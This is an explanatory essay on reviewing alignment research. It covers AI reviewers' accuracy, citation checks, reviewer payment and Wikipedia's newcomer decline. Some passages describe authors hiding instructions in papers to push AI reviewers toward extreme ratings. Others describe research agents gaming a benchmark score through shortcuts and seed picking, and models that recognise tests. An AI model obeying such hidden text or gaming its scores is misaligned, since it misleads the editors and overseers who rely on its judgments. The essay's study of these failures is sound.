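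Many human reviewers don't have time to look at an author's code. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the code and supplementary files for papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. One agent noticed that a chemistry program passed a matrix to an equation solver without checking that the solver could handle it. When the agent ran the solver on a problematic matrix, the solver crashed. The chemistry paper's authors could reproduce the crash themselves instead of relying on the AI's claim.

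An AI with the right tools may not use them, though. Zubeldia and colleagues ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with two sets of instructions. When they asked only for a referee report, it read the paper and replied without running any code. When they gave it detailed instructions, it wrote 21 scripts and detected 91% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers, up from 42%.

It never downloaded a cited paper in either case, although it could have. Zubeldia and colleagues' own system, Skepthical, is required to retrieve the cited papers. It found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 27%. In machine learning, requiring retrieval gave no advantage, probably because the models already knew the literature. Alignment research overlaps with machine learning, but much of it appears in forum posts that models may know less well, so an alignment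 venue should probably require retrieval.

Even at 47%, most misused citations got through. Checking that a reference exists is much easier. Biswas and colleagues checked all 1,356 references in a random sample of 100 of the AAAI reviews and found one mistake, a real paper listed under the wrong venue. Invented references are therefore no longer a good way to spot a bad AI review, but real sources that do not support the text remain a problem, as Wikipedia's volunteers have found.

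Reviewers also can't rerun code that isn't available. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a 2018 study in which researchers requested the materials behind 204 *Science* papers and could reproduce only 26% of them. Even when a rerun succeeds, as with curl's reproducers, someone has to judge what the result means.

### Novelty and importance

In open-ended feedback, AAAI participants most often criticised the AI reviews for poor judgment of a paper's novelty, significance and impact. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar gap when they compared AI comments with official conference reviews. Human reviewers wrote 39% of all the comments but 80% of those about novelty and other concerns with the paper as a whole.

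Kim and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers. Among the correct criticisms, the scientists rated the AI's as more significant than the best human reviewer's. They judged 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% for the best human.

These results are compatible, because Kim and colleagues measured whether a criticism mattered to the paper, and an AI can find an important flaw without being able to judge whether the paper is worth publishing. The AI was also limited to five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers averaged nearly nine. That limit may have led it to leave out minor complaints. If so, limiting the number of criticisms would be an easy way to reduce nitpicking.

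*Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) tests overall judgment more directly. It uses evaluations from The Unjournal, which pays experts to evaluate working papers in economics and social science and publishes the results. GPT-5 Pro rated 45 of these papers using the same criteria as the experts. The study compared their overall scores by rank correlation, which is 1 when two raters put papers in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated.

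| Comparison | Rank correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Two human experts | 0.43 | 0.13 to 0.66 |
| GPT-5 Pro and the experts' average | 0.52 | 0.26 to 0.70 |
| GPT-5 Pro and one expert (estimated) | 0.44 | not given |

The 0.52 is inflated because averaging the experts' scores cancels out some of their individual quirks. After adjusting for this, GPT-5 Pro agreed with an expert about as well as another expert did, but the intervals are so wide that its agreement could be clearly better or clearly worse than the other expert's.

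The experts also agree so little with each other that agreeing with them is a modest achievement. GPT-5 Pro scored papers about six points higher than the experts on average, on a scale of 0 to 100, and scored very good and very bad papers too close to the middle. An editor who rejected everything below a fixed AI score could let through many papers that experts would reject. The Unjournal also selects papers that seem worth an expert's time, so the results are weak evidence of how well an AI would pick out a newcomer's sound paper from a pile of unsound ones.

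### Reviewing the reviews

At the ICLR 2025 conference, AI gave feedback on human reviews instead of reviewing the papers. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half of the 44,831 reviews were randomly selected as eligible for feedback, and 18,946 received it. A system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 looked for vague criticisms, questions the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Only the reviewer and the conference's chairs could see its suggestions, and the reviewer could ignore them.

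Of the reviewers who received feedback, 27% revised their reviews, compared with 9% of the control group, so the feedback probably prompted about 17% of recipients to revise.

Thakkar and colleagues then asked two AI researchers to compare original and revised reviews without knowing which was which. The researchers preferred the revision 89% of the time, but they saw only 100 pairs, all from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions. Revised reviews were also about 80 words longer on average, and Thakkar and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people tend to overrate long reviews. The 89% preference is good evidence that reviewers who took the advice wrote clearer reviews, but it does not show that their criticisms were more often correct.

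The feedback did not significantly change the acceptance rate, which was 32.3% for papers with at least one review eligible for feedback and 30.8% for the others. The feedback may still have helped the conference choose better papers, but Thakkar and colleagues did not measure that.

This use of AI seems low-risk, because a bad suggestion wastes only a minute of the reviewer's time and the author never sees it. But using AI this way does little for a venue that is short of reviewers, because a person still has to write each review.

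### False alarms

AI reviewers can also waste people's time by reporting errors that do not exist. In Kim and colleagues' study, scientists judged 14–18% of the AI reviewers' criticisms to be wrong or unclear, compared with 8% of the best human reviewer's. Zubeldia and colleagues found lower rates on their clean papers, under 10% for most systems, but they counted only clearly false flags and relied on AI judges and software to identify them.

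Claims of mathematical errors were the least reliable. Across the leading systems, 30% of these claims were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general criticisms. Zubeldia and colleagues used Skepthical's own mathematics checker to decide which were false, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, an editor should not reject a proof just because an AI flags an error in it.

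Even correct comments take time to read. In Litvak's test, the system that found the most errors made 512 comments on ten papers, or about seven for each planted error it found. Some of the comments that didn't identify a planted error were probably right, since the original papers had faults of their own. But at five minutes each, the 51 comments on an average paper would take over four hours to go through, twice what Arbuzov and colleagues allowed for an entire review.

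Nguyen and colleagues put their system online for anyone to use. Users liked 407 comments and disliked 283, though they voted on only 2.5% of those they saw. About 39% of the disliked comments were false alarms, 17% were trivial, and 15% demanded unreasonable detail. An experienced author can dismiss such comments quickly, but a newcomer who relied on AI to write the paper may not know which ones to dismiss and could make the paper worse by following them all.

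### Writing for the AI reviewer

Once authors know that an AI will review their papers, some will tailor their writing to it. The crudest method is to hide instructions in the file, for example in white text on a white background. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) reports a test of this with GPT-5-mini on 1,441 conference papers. A general hidden instruction could not reshape the whole review, but instructions aimed at particular parts could produce extreme ratings and suppress mention of weaknesses. AAAI kept its exact prompts secret to make such attacks harder. A venue can also give the AI only what a person would see on the page, which removes hidden text but not persuasive visible text.

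Authors can also have an LLM reword a paper until the AI reviewer accepts it. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) calls this laundering. Suppose an AI reviewer passes an unsound paper 10% of the time, and each rewording has an independent chance of passing. After ten attempts, the author has a 65% chance of finding a version that passes (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If the reviewer is publicly available, the author can make all ten attempts before submitting, and the venue sees only the final version.

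An author who runs an AI reviewer before submitting and fixes a real error saves everyone time. This practice becomes a problem when hiding a flaw is easier than fixing it, and Litvak's results suggest that an author can easily hide a flaw by deleting the sentence that would have revealed it.

Honest authors can cause a similar problem by using the same model as the venue. Suppose a set of drafts contains 100 errors, and the authors use a model to find and fix 70 of them. A different reviewer that also finds 70% of errors, and whose misses are independent of the model's, would then leave only nine. But if the venue uses the authors' model, nearly all of the remaining 30 could get through, because that model has already missed them. Litvak ran each general-purpose model three times on the same papers, and the repeat runs found no additional errors.

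Models may also favour writing like their own. In a simulation in *LLM-REVal* (2025), LLM reviewers scored LLM-written papers higher than human-written papers on the same topic, while human reviewers showed no such preference. An AI reviewer with this bias would favour the heavily AI-written papers that editors at *Organization Science* mostly rejected.

Newcomers face another bias. *Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) changed only the information about a paper's authors and found that LLM reviewers consistently favoured authors from highly ranked institutions. A venue can easily address this by removing names and affiliations before the AI reads the paper.

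### Different models, evidence and audits

Using several different models helps, but less than one might expect. The six models that Nguyen and colleagues tested found between 33% and 72% of the planted errors. If their misses had been independent, fewer than 1% of the errors would have been missed by all six, but 17% were. That is still better than the best single model, which missed 28%. In Litvak's test, all the systems together found 93 errors, compared with 71 for the best one.

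Some errors are hard for any reviewer to find, but AI reviewers also make similar judgments. Kim and colleagues found that two AI reviewers of the same paper made the same criticism about 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine AI judges whose errors were so correlated that the panel provided only as much information as about two independent votes. Combining comments from several models also combines their false alarms, so a venue that does this needs a way to discard bad comments.

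One way to make AI reviews easier to check is to require evidence for every criticism. In Kim and colleagues' study, each AI criticism had to include quotations from the paper, its code or another source, and an explanation of why they mattered. An editor can check a quotation or rerun a script much faster than they can assess a bare claim that the method is flawed. The drawback is that an AI may leave out criticisms it cannot support with such evidence. The ICLR system rarely flagged reviewers' misunderstandings of a paper, largely because it had to be certain and quote the passage that proved the reviewer wrong. Missing experiments are even harder to document, since there is no passage to quote.

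Venues should also have people audit a random sample of the papers the AI reviewed, including ones it passed, because checking only the papers it flags would never reveal what it misses. Suppose an editor checks 50 passed papers and finds no serious errors. If the editor would notice every serious error, the true share of passed papers with one is probably below 6%, at 95% confidence. But if the editor would notice only a third of them, as human reviewers did in some of the planted-error trials, the share could be as high as 17%. Mixing in a few papers with planted errors would show how much the AI and the auditors each miss, as long as neither knows which papers those are.

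People can't act as independent auditors once they have seen an AI's verdict. The Alignment journal plans to show reviewers an AI report only after they have submitted their own, which avoids this problem but duplicates some work.

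## How much alignment research can someone other than its author check?

Reviewers, human or AI, can check a theorem against the rules of logic, but they may have nothing comparable for an argument about how future AI systems will behave. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls a task crisp if experts can verify success and reliably agree on the answer, and fuzzy if it has no clear criteria and reasonable experts may disagree. Writing the code for an experiment is crisp, while deciding what the results imply is fuzzy. Most alignment research involves both kinds of task, so reviewers can usually check only part of a paper.

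### Five kinds of contribution

The table sorts contributions by the best check they allow. The costs are rough estimates for a short paper.

| Contribution | Best check | Cost | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal result | A Lean proof, and an expert who reads the statement | Minutes of computing and an hour or more of reading, once the Lean proof exists | Whether the assumptions fit real AI systems |
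| Experiment on an open model, with code | Rerunning the code, then varying the experiment | Hours of computing and a day or two of an expert's time | Whether the result holds for other models, and whether the measure captures the property |
| Experiment on a private model | Access for outsiders, or a similar experiment on an open model | Weeks, and the company's consent | Anything the company withholds |
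| Interpretability explanation | Predicting what a change to the network will do, with random changes for comparison | Days | Whether another explanation fits equally well |
| Conceptual argument | Experts who look for counterexamples and hidden assumptions | Several hours per expert, with no clear end | Whether the premises hold for future AI |

Anyone can download an open model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so a reviewer can repeat an experiment on the model exactly. Newcomers can also test a closed model through a company's paid service, but they cannot look inside it, and the company may change or retire it before anyone repeats the test. Under a standard author checklist, reproduced in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), companies may limit access to closed models, but other researchers should still have some way to reproduce or verify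 the results.

An interpretability explanation is a claim about why a network behaves as it does, for example that one part of it tracks whether the user is angry. Rerunning the original experiment cannot test that claim, so a reviewer has to use the explanation to predict something new and then check the prediction.

Conceptual arguments are the hardest to check. For example, a reviewer might spend four hours looking for a counterexample to the argument that an AI pursuing almost any goal will have a reason to resist being switched off. Finding none would be some evidence that the argument is sound, but wouldn't prove it.

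Some contributions belong in more than one row. For example, if Lean certified the theorem in the off-switch game, readers might put too much trust in what the game implies about real AI systems.

### A newcomer's claim about flattery

This example and its numbers are invented. A newcomer working with an AI coding agent reports that switching off one attention head in an open model removes the model's sycophancy, or tendency to flatter users. The model has 1,024 attention heads, which are small units that move information between words. The newcomer wrote 200 questions in which a user confidently gives a wrong answer and asks whether it is right. The model agreed with 60% of these users normally and 22% with the head switched off.

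A reviewer reruns the code in an hour and gets 59% and 23%. Small differences between runs are normal because the model's output is partly random. A rerun would repeat any bug in the scoring, so the reviewer also reads 30 of the model's answers and confirms that the code scored them correctly.

The newcomer had tried every head and reported the best one, so luck could have played a part. With 200 questions, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The largest of 1,024 random errors is typically about 3.2 times that. Even if no head had any effect, the best one could therefore seem to reduce agreement by about 11 points. The newcomer's drop of 38 points is much too large to be explained by picking the luckiest head.

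Damaging any part of a network may degrade its output in general, which may make it agree with people less. As a control, the reviewer then randomly picks 100 other heads that affect the model's output about as much overall and switches them off one at a time. The largest drop in agreement is eight points, so the newcomer's head is unusual.

Turning the head off has less effect on other prompts. When users ask for an opinion on a bad poem or business plan, the model overpraises 70% of them normally and 66% with the head off. The reviewer also repeats the newcomer's search in two other open models and finds a similar head in only one.

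To look for side effects, the reviewer tests users who are right.

| User's answer | Model agrees normally | Model agrees with the head off |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 60% | 22% |
| Right | 95% | 58% |

With equal numbers of right and wrong users, the model responds correctly 67.5% of the time normally and 68% with the head off. Turning the head off makes the model disagree with users more often, but no better at distinguishing right users from wrong ones.

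A search of earlier work turns up a forum post about heads that affect agreement in general, which the newcomer's AI had missed.

Finally, the reviewer asks whether the test measures flattery. A model may accept a wrong answer because it does not know the right one. The model gives the same wrong answer to 50 of the 200 questions even without the user's opinion, so those 50 cases look more like ignorance than flattery.

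The newcomer has found a head that affects how readily one or two models agree with factual claims. That may be worth a short post, but it is much less than the paper claimed. Every number in the paper was right, but like most of DeepMind's technically correct Erdős proofs, it answered a different question from the one people cared about. An AI agent could do nearly all the reruns cheaply. The most useful step was thinking to test cases where the user is right, and once one reviewer has thought of that, a venue can ask for it in every later paper on flattery.

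### What changed when researchers looked again

Nobody seems to have published a figure for the share of alignment findings that replicate. In interpretability, though, later work has changed how researchers understand some well-known results. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes two cases.

Some tools break a network's internal activity into thousands of pieces called latents. Researchers often treat each latent as a basic unit that stands for one concept. The user decides how many latents the tool produces, and a 2025 study showed that latents from a tool of one size break down into latents from a tool of another size. The earlier measurements could all be accurate, but an individual latent may partly reflect the size the user chose.

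The other case involves crosscoders, which researchers use to find latents that two models share and latents that only one of them has. This could reveal, for example, what a round of training added to a model. Researchers later traced some of the seemingly exclusive latents to the crosscoder's training method, though nobody has estimated how many. A corrected version still picks out the expected difference in behaviour, so part of the original finding still holds.

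Rerunning the original code would not have exposed either problem. Researchers had to change the tool and see what happened to the result. Experts made both mistakes, so a newcomer who carefully follows the field's standard methods can still get a misleading result.

Outsiders cannot check every important finding. According to the survey, several of its measurements come from companies' own reports on private models. Other researchers can examine the methods and reported observations, but they can do little to repeat the measurements without access to the models.

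### When AI agents do the research

AI agents can now run alignment experiments from start to finish, and their work gives some idea of what AI-assisted newcomers may produce. In the best-documented test, reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the open problem of training a strong model on a weaker model's labels, some of which are wrong. The problem stands in for people supervising an AI more capable than they are.

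The problem has a clear score, called performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − weak teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would reach 80% accuracy if it learned from correct labels. A PGR of 0.5 then means the student reached 70%.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods for predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude, working in parallel and sharing their findings, reached 0.97 in five days. In the example above, those scores would mean accuracies of 64.6% and 79.4%. The agents' work took 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000.

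The agents could submit as many predictions as they liked and see the score each time, so they had many chances to fit their methods to that particular test. Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the agents' ideas on new tasks. One worked for checking both mathematics and code, while the other worked only for mathematics. They also tried a method with a PGR of 0.78 on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, and it improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. A reader who saw only the original score would have expected a much larger improvement. Wen and colleagues suspect that they adapted the method badly, so the result does not prove that it cannot work at that scale.

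Some agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct. On the coding task, an agent worked out which solutions came from the same AI model, and which models' solutions tended to be right. Agents also picked the random seeds that happened to score best. Wen and colleagues had not anticipated all these tricks, although they had balanced the data and removed the answers from the agents' computers to prevent cheating. Limiting submissions stopped the tricks only when the limit was very strict, such as ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work.

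A newcomer might not recognise such a shortcut in their own agent's results. They would see a high score and code that reproduces it, and so would a reviewer who only ran the code.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) gave agents more familiar problems, such as deception and flattery. The agents, built with Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one failure at a time, and their fixes were judged on benchmarks chosen in advance. The best of their methods beat ideas from 28 researchers who averaged two and a half years in AI safety. The comparison favoured the agents, because each person had up to eight hours to develop one idea and could not revise it after seeing results. Still, starting the agents off with human ideas did not improve their results. On problems like these, a newcomer may therefore contribute much more by noticing that a benchmark measures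 the wrong thing than by suggesting a direction.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), human experts reviewed two projects that had no such benchmark. The agents read the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers, and people stepped in only for practical matters until the papers were done. The engineering went well, although nine of 11 people surveyed had expected agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve. The experts' main complaints were about the reasoning. One could not see why what the agent had studied mattered, and the other objected to a huge leap from a few experiments to a general conclusion. Similarly, the agent in the second project wrote in its own final review that finding nothing with six hand-picked statistics did not settle the matter. Two projects are too few to show how often agents make these mistakes, but LessWrong's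 moderators had noticed the same kind in newcomers' posts.

Agents can keep a record of everything they tried, which is an advantage for reviewers. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes an experiment on whether such records help people find errors. Machine-learning researchers look for mistakes in an agent-written paper that the experimenters have deliberately corrupted. One group gets the code and may not use AI. The other also gets saved stages of the agent's work and an AI that answers questions about them. This design cannot separate the value of the records from the value of AI help, but adding a third group with an ordinary chatbot would fix that. A full record for the newcomer's flattery paper would have shown immediately that the agent tried all 1,024 heads.

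### When the evidence is private

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks from its own models. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, widespread misalignment that the company has missed. It concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low. Much of the evidence comes from private models and from Anthropic's monitoring of how its staff use them.

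In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had Anthropic's internal version of the report but no other evidence, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

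Examples that Anthropic left out of the public report made METR think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An equally skilled reader of the public report would probably have trusted the monitoring more. Readers of METR's review have to take its judgment partly on trust, because they cannot see the examples either.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but did neither. METR says its conclusions did not change during Anthropic's checks before publication. This is reassuring about this review, though a company's right to veto could still make reviewers more cautious.

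METR had much more access for a later assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a list of what it could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and even the METR and Anthropic researchers who had seen it were unsure how to put it together.

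Research on a private model can be hard to check because outsiders may not see the evidence, and those who do may still disagree about what it means. More access helps only with the first problem. Newcomers will rarely get that access, but they can look for gaps in the published argument or test one of its assumptions on an open model.

### Is it easier to judge alignment research than to do it?

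If judging research is much easier than doing it, a few experts could keep up with many newcomers and AI agents. Researchers disagree about whether judging alignment research is that much easier.

The best argument that checking research is easier than producing it is that an author has to get every step right, while a critic needs to find only one bad step. In the flattery example, the reviewer showed that the claim was too strong by testing cases where the user was right, without having to discover the head or understand how it worked.

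Allen-Zhu and Xu (2025), whose proposal the Alignment Journal discusses in its plans for AI tools, rank four tasks from hardest to easiest: writing a paper, reviewing it, auditing someone else's review, and deciding between an author and a reviewer who have both made their case. They argue that AI models can already do the last task reliably, because each side points out the other's mistakes. Complexity theory offers some support, since theorists believe that a checker with little computing power can verify far more by questioning a powerful but untrusted prover than by reading a short written proof. But that theory is about statements with exact meanings, and Allen-Zhu and Xu's evidence comes from a single rejected conference paper.

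Wen and colleagues offer a more practical version, arguing that AI can already automate research whose outcome can be scored, and that people should focus on choosing good measures. A few people could then supervise a lot of work. But choosing a measure is itself a fuzzy task, and their own agents found ways around the one they had.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that important parts of alignment research are hard for anyone to judge. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, because they cannot release a very capable AI and wait to see if it causes a disaster. They must then judge how much the substitutes tell them about whether that AI is safe. People's judgments on such questions can all err in the same direction, so asking more people may not help.

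AI-written research will probably make alignment work even harder to check. Developers train models partly on human approval, which removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI can also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer checking the paper's logic would have no reason to look at file names.

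Combining the evidence from several tests is also difficult. Suppose a company runs five tests, and each one misses a dangerous model 20% of the time. If the misses are independent, all five tests miss it about once in 3,000 times (0.2⁵). But if there is also a 10% chance that the model recognises all five tests and behaves well in them, the chance that they all miss it is at least 10%, over 300 times higher. Each test report could be accurate and the overall conclusion still badly wrong. This is a realistic concern, since one limitation listed in Anthropic's risk report is that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

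Scientists in other fields also make errors of judgment, and later experiments usually expose them. For much of the 19th century, physicists believed that light travelled through an "aether", until experiments and then relativity led them to drop the idea. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers cannot rely on this process, because the failure that exposes the error might be a catastrophe. Their argument is strong for future systems that could do enormous damage, but weaker for problems such as flattery, which people can observe in today's chatbots and fix by trial and error.

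Confirming that a conclusion is true can be as hard as the research itself, but it is often easier to show that an argument fails than to make one that works. METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR could say this without proving that the risk was high. Even so, this kind of criticism is unreliable, since human reviewers missed most of the planted errors in the trials described above.

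Reviewers at a venue with many weak submissions can reject a lot of unsound work by finding one serious flaw in each paper. They have more trouble recognising the few newcomers with a good conceptual argument, because no single check can show that such an argument is right.

### What the Alignment Journal can check

The Alignment Journal aims to review papers more carefully than a busy conference would. It launched with eight senior editors, who make its scholarly decisions and usually recruit another researcher to run each review. Papers under review appear on its homepage, where researchers can offer to review them, so someone with the right expertise can become a reviewer without knowing the editors.

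The Alignment Journal tentatively plans to pay each reviewer between $500 and $2,000 per paper. One possible scheme starts at $100 plus $20 a page, doubles this for an excellent review and adds bonuses for finishing early. An excellent review of a 20-page paper, finished two weeks early and chosen as the basis for a public summary, would earn $1,500. In a trial at the 2025 ODYSSEY conference, smaller payments came to about $850 a paper. Reviewers submitted their first reports promptly but were slower to reply to authors afterwards, so paying only for the report may not be enough.

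The journal expects to spend an average of about $3,000 a paper on reviewers. At that rate, reviewing the 507 posts that LessWrong accepted in February 2026 would cost about $1.5 million. Even with generous donors, the journal can afford such reviews only for papers its editors have already selected.

Each accepted paper will come with a reviewer abstract, in which a reviewer explains what the paper does, how it relates to earlier work, what its weaknesses are and who should read it. Authors can ask for changes, and can withdraw the paper if they cannot accept the final text. There was very little conflict over these abstracts in the ODYSSEY trial. They suit alignment research well because they let a reviewer give a partial judgment that a plain acceptance would hide, for example that a proof is correct but one assumption is doubtful for real AI systems.

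Reviewers are anonymous during the review, but the journal normally names them if it accepts the paper, which gives them a reason to be careful about what they let through. Naming reviewers does less to prevent mistaken rejections, because the reviewers of rejected papers stay anonymous. Rejected authors can publish the exchange, though, so that others can judge whether the decision was fair.

The journal's planned AI tools mostly handle the parts of reviewing that people can check quickly. The first priority is finding reviewers, since an editor can ignore a bad suggestion. The journal also wants an AI to look for serious, easily verified problems at desk review. If the AI proves accurate, it could return papers with such problems before an editor reads them. Authors could resubmit after confirming that they had considered the criticism and fixed any real problems, so a false alarm would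 delay a good paper but not rule it out. Editors may also use AI-text detectors to decide where to look more closely. The journal plans to let authors use AI freely, provided they take responsibility for their claims.

These plans will probably help most with formal results, where AI can find algebra errors and a well-chosen reviewer can judge whether the assumptions are reasonable. Better-matched reviewers and reviewer abstracts should help with conceptual arguments, but AI tools will help less there.

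Reviewers will consider how easily others can repeat an experiment, and the reviewer abstract should warn readers if the authors have not shared the necessary code or data. If the experiment used a private model, the journal may only be able to warn readers, because it cannot give reviewers access to the model.

The journal's scope also excludes much of what newcomers now produce. According to *The Alignment Journal: Organization, Personnel, and Scope*, editors will normally reject interpretability papers that report findings about a model without a formal claim about what such findings can establish. They will also reject most papers that only present a benchmark, or a training technique judged mainly by its performance. They would reject the newcomer's flattery paper at desk review even if it were corrected to include every control. Its author would have to submit it to a machine-learning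 conference or post it on a forum, where it might never be read as carefully.

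## How can a field stay strict without losing the newcomers it needs?

Newcomers whose work is rejected or never read carefully may give up, and some of them would have become the reviewers that alignment research lacks. The best data on this come from Wikipedia, where the number of active editors (people who make at least five edits a month) peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then fell for years. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012) attributes the fall partly to the quality control that volunteers had built to cope with Wikipedia's rapid growth.

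### Good newcomers who left Wikipedia

Rejections might have risen because worse editors were arriving. To check, Halfaker and colleagues took a random sample of 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. Two researchers and three Wikipedia volunteers read their first edits without seeing the dates and judged whether each newcomer meant well. On a set that all five read, 93.6% of their ratings agreed with the group's.

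The share of newcomers who meant well fell from 92% in early 2005 to 80% in early 2006, and then changed little. But over the next year, far more of them had their work undone, and far fewer stayed.

| Well-meaning newcomers | Early 2006 | Early 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Had an edit reverted in their first session | 6.1% | 18.2% |
| Still editing at least two months later | 25.6% | 11.7% |

In a regression on 1,708 well-meaning newcomers, those with a reverted edit had about 40% lower odds of staying. The odds were lower still when the reverting editor used a software tool. The size of that further drop is uncertain, anywhere from 3% to nearly 99%, probably because the sample contained few such cases.

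Halfaker and colleagues suspect that the tools made rejection too impersonal. One tool, Huggle, is designed for judging edits as fast as possible. When newcomers tried to discuss a revert, Huggle users replied 7% of the time, compared with 56% in 2010 for editors who reverted by hand. The tools also tended to let people only accept or reject an edit, which may have discouraged them from fixing flawed but useful ones.

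These data do not prove that rejection drove people away. Newcomers whose edits get reverted may be less skilled or less committed than other well-meaning newcomers, and so more likely to leave anyway. First-session reverts were also too rare to explain most of the decline. Even if every newcomer with a reverted edit had left, the rise in reverts would have lowered the share who stayed by only about three percentage points, but that share fell by 14. Deleted articles and later rejections may account for some of the rest.

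The Community Data Science Collective's *Revisiting the 'Rise and Decline'* (2018) describes the same pattern on 769 other wikis. These wikis peaked in different years, so the spread of Facebook or smartphones is an unlikely cause. They also had few bots or automated tools, so a community can probably decline without them. The researchers do not think anyone has a satisfying explanation yet.

### Experiments in welcoming people

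If a cold reception drives newcomers away, a warmer one should keep more of them. Wikipedia's experiments have mostly failed to find this.

The best result comes from the Teahouse, a page where new editors can ask experienced ones questions. Between October 2014 and January 2015, researchers invited about 200 new editors a day and left 50 others uninvited as a control group (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Teahouse retention analysis*). The invited editors were more likely to stay (Morgan and Halfaker, 2018, *Evaluating the Impact of the Wikipedia Teahouse on newcomer socialization and retention*). But Bayer (2024), in *"Newcomer Homepage" feature mostly fails to boost new editors*, notes that other researchers think this may be a false positive, because the study made several comparisons and one can look significant by chance.

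The Wikipedia Adventure was a tutorial with missions and badges. Players liked it and said they had learned from it. Community Data Science Collective's *Adventures in onboarding new users on Wikipedia* reports an experiment that invited 1,751 of 1,967 new editors to play. The invitation had no significant effect on how much or how well they edited over the next six months. Only 386 people played any of it, and the control group had just 216, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

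*Increasing Participation in Peer Production Communities with the Newcomer Homepage* (Warncke-Wang, Ho and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest experiment, which covered roughly 245,000 new accounts on 27 non-English Wikipedias. The experiment tested a page that suggested easy edits and gave each newcomer a mentor to ask for help. About 23% of newcomers made a first edit within a day without an invitation to the page, and inviting them raised that share by less than one percentage point. The invitation did not affect whether people stayed, how much they edited or how often others reverted their work. It also distracted people who had been in the middle of an edit when they registered.

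All three experiments tested an invitation, which many newcomers ignore, so they are a weak test of close mentoring. Explaining a rejection looks more promising. Temple University's *If at first you don't succeed, try, try again* (2025) describes a study of rejected questions on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other. Better explanations of why a question was rejected raised the share of people who contributed again by about 21.7 percentage points.

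### Learning alignment research from a mentor

Training programmes in alignment research give newcomers much more help than Wikipedia does. MATS pays fellows to work with a mentor for about three months, mostly in Berkeley or London. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, runs part-time projects of similar length and says that many successful applicants had no research experience.

MATS and SPAR are both growing. MATS had 98 fellows and 57 mentors in one round (*Summer 2025*), and a year later it announced 120 fellows and 100 mentors (*Summer 2026*). Those 120 fellows equal a fifth of the estimated 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety. SPAR offered 46 projects in spring 2025. That autumn, it expected to take over 200 people for more than 80 projects (SPAR, 2025), and by spring 2026 it had over 130 projects.

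Mentored newcomers can do important work. Anthropic describes a project from its own fellowship that studied subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through apparently unrelated data. A model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers developed the same preference. The effect appeared only when both models had started from the same base model.

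The programmes' own contribution is harder to estimate. MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. But it selects fellows using reference checks, coding tests, work tests and interviews, so many would probably have found such jobs anyway. If 60% would have, the programme raised the share by only 15 percentage points. MATS could estimate its effect better by following up applicants who narrowly missed a place. Even then, having a job in the field does not show that someone's research is sound.

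SPAR's acceptance rates are also hard to interpret. In autumn 2025, SPAR accepted 13% of people who applied to one or two projects, 20% of those who applied to three to five, and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. If every application had the same independent chance, the rate for the last group would be around 50%. Mentors may tend to turn down the same people, or people who apply widely may write weaker applications. SPAR encourages people to apply to many projects, which is good advice for each applicant but gives mentors more to read, especially now that AI can write applications.

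### Mentors' time

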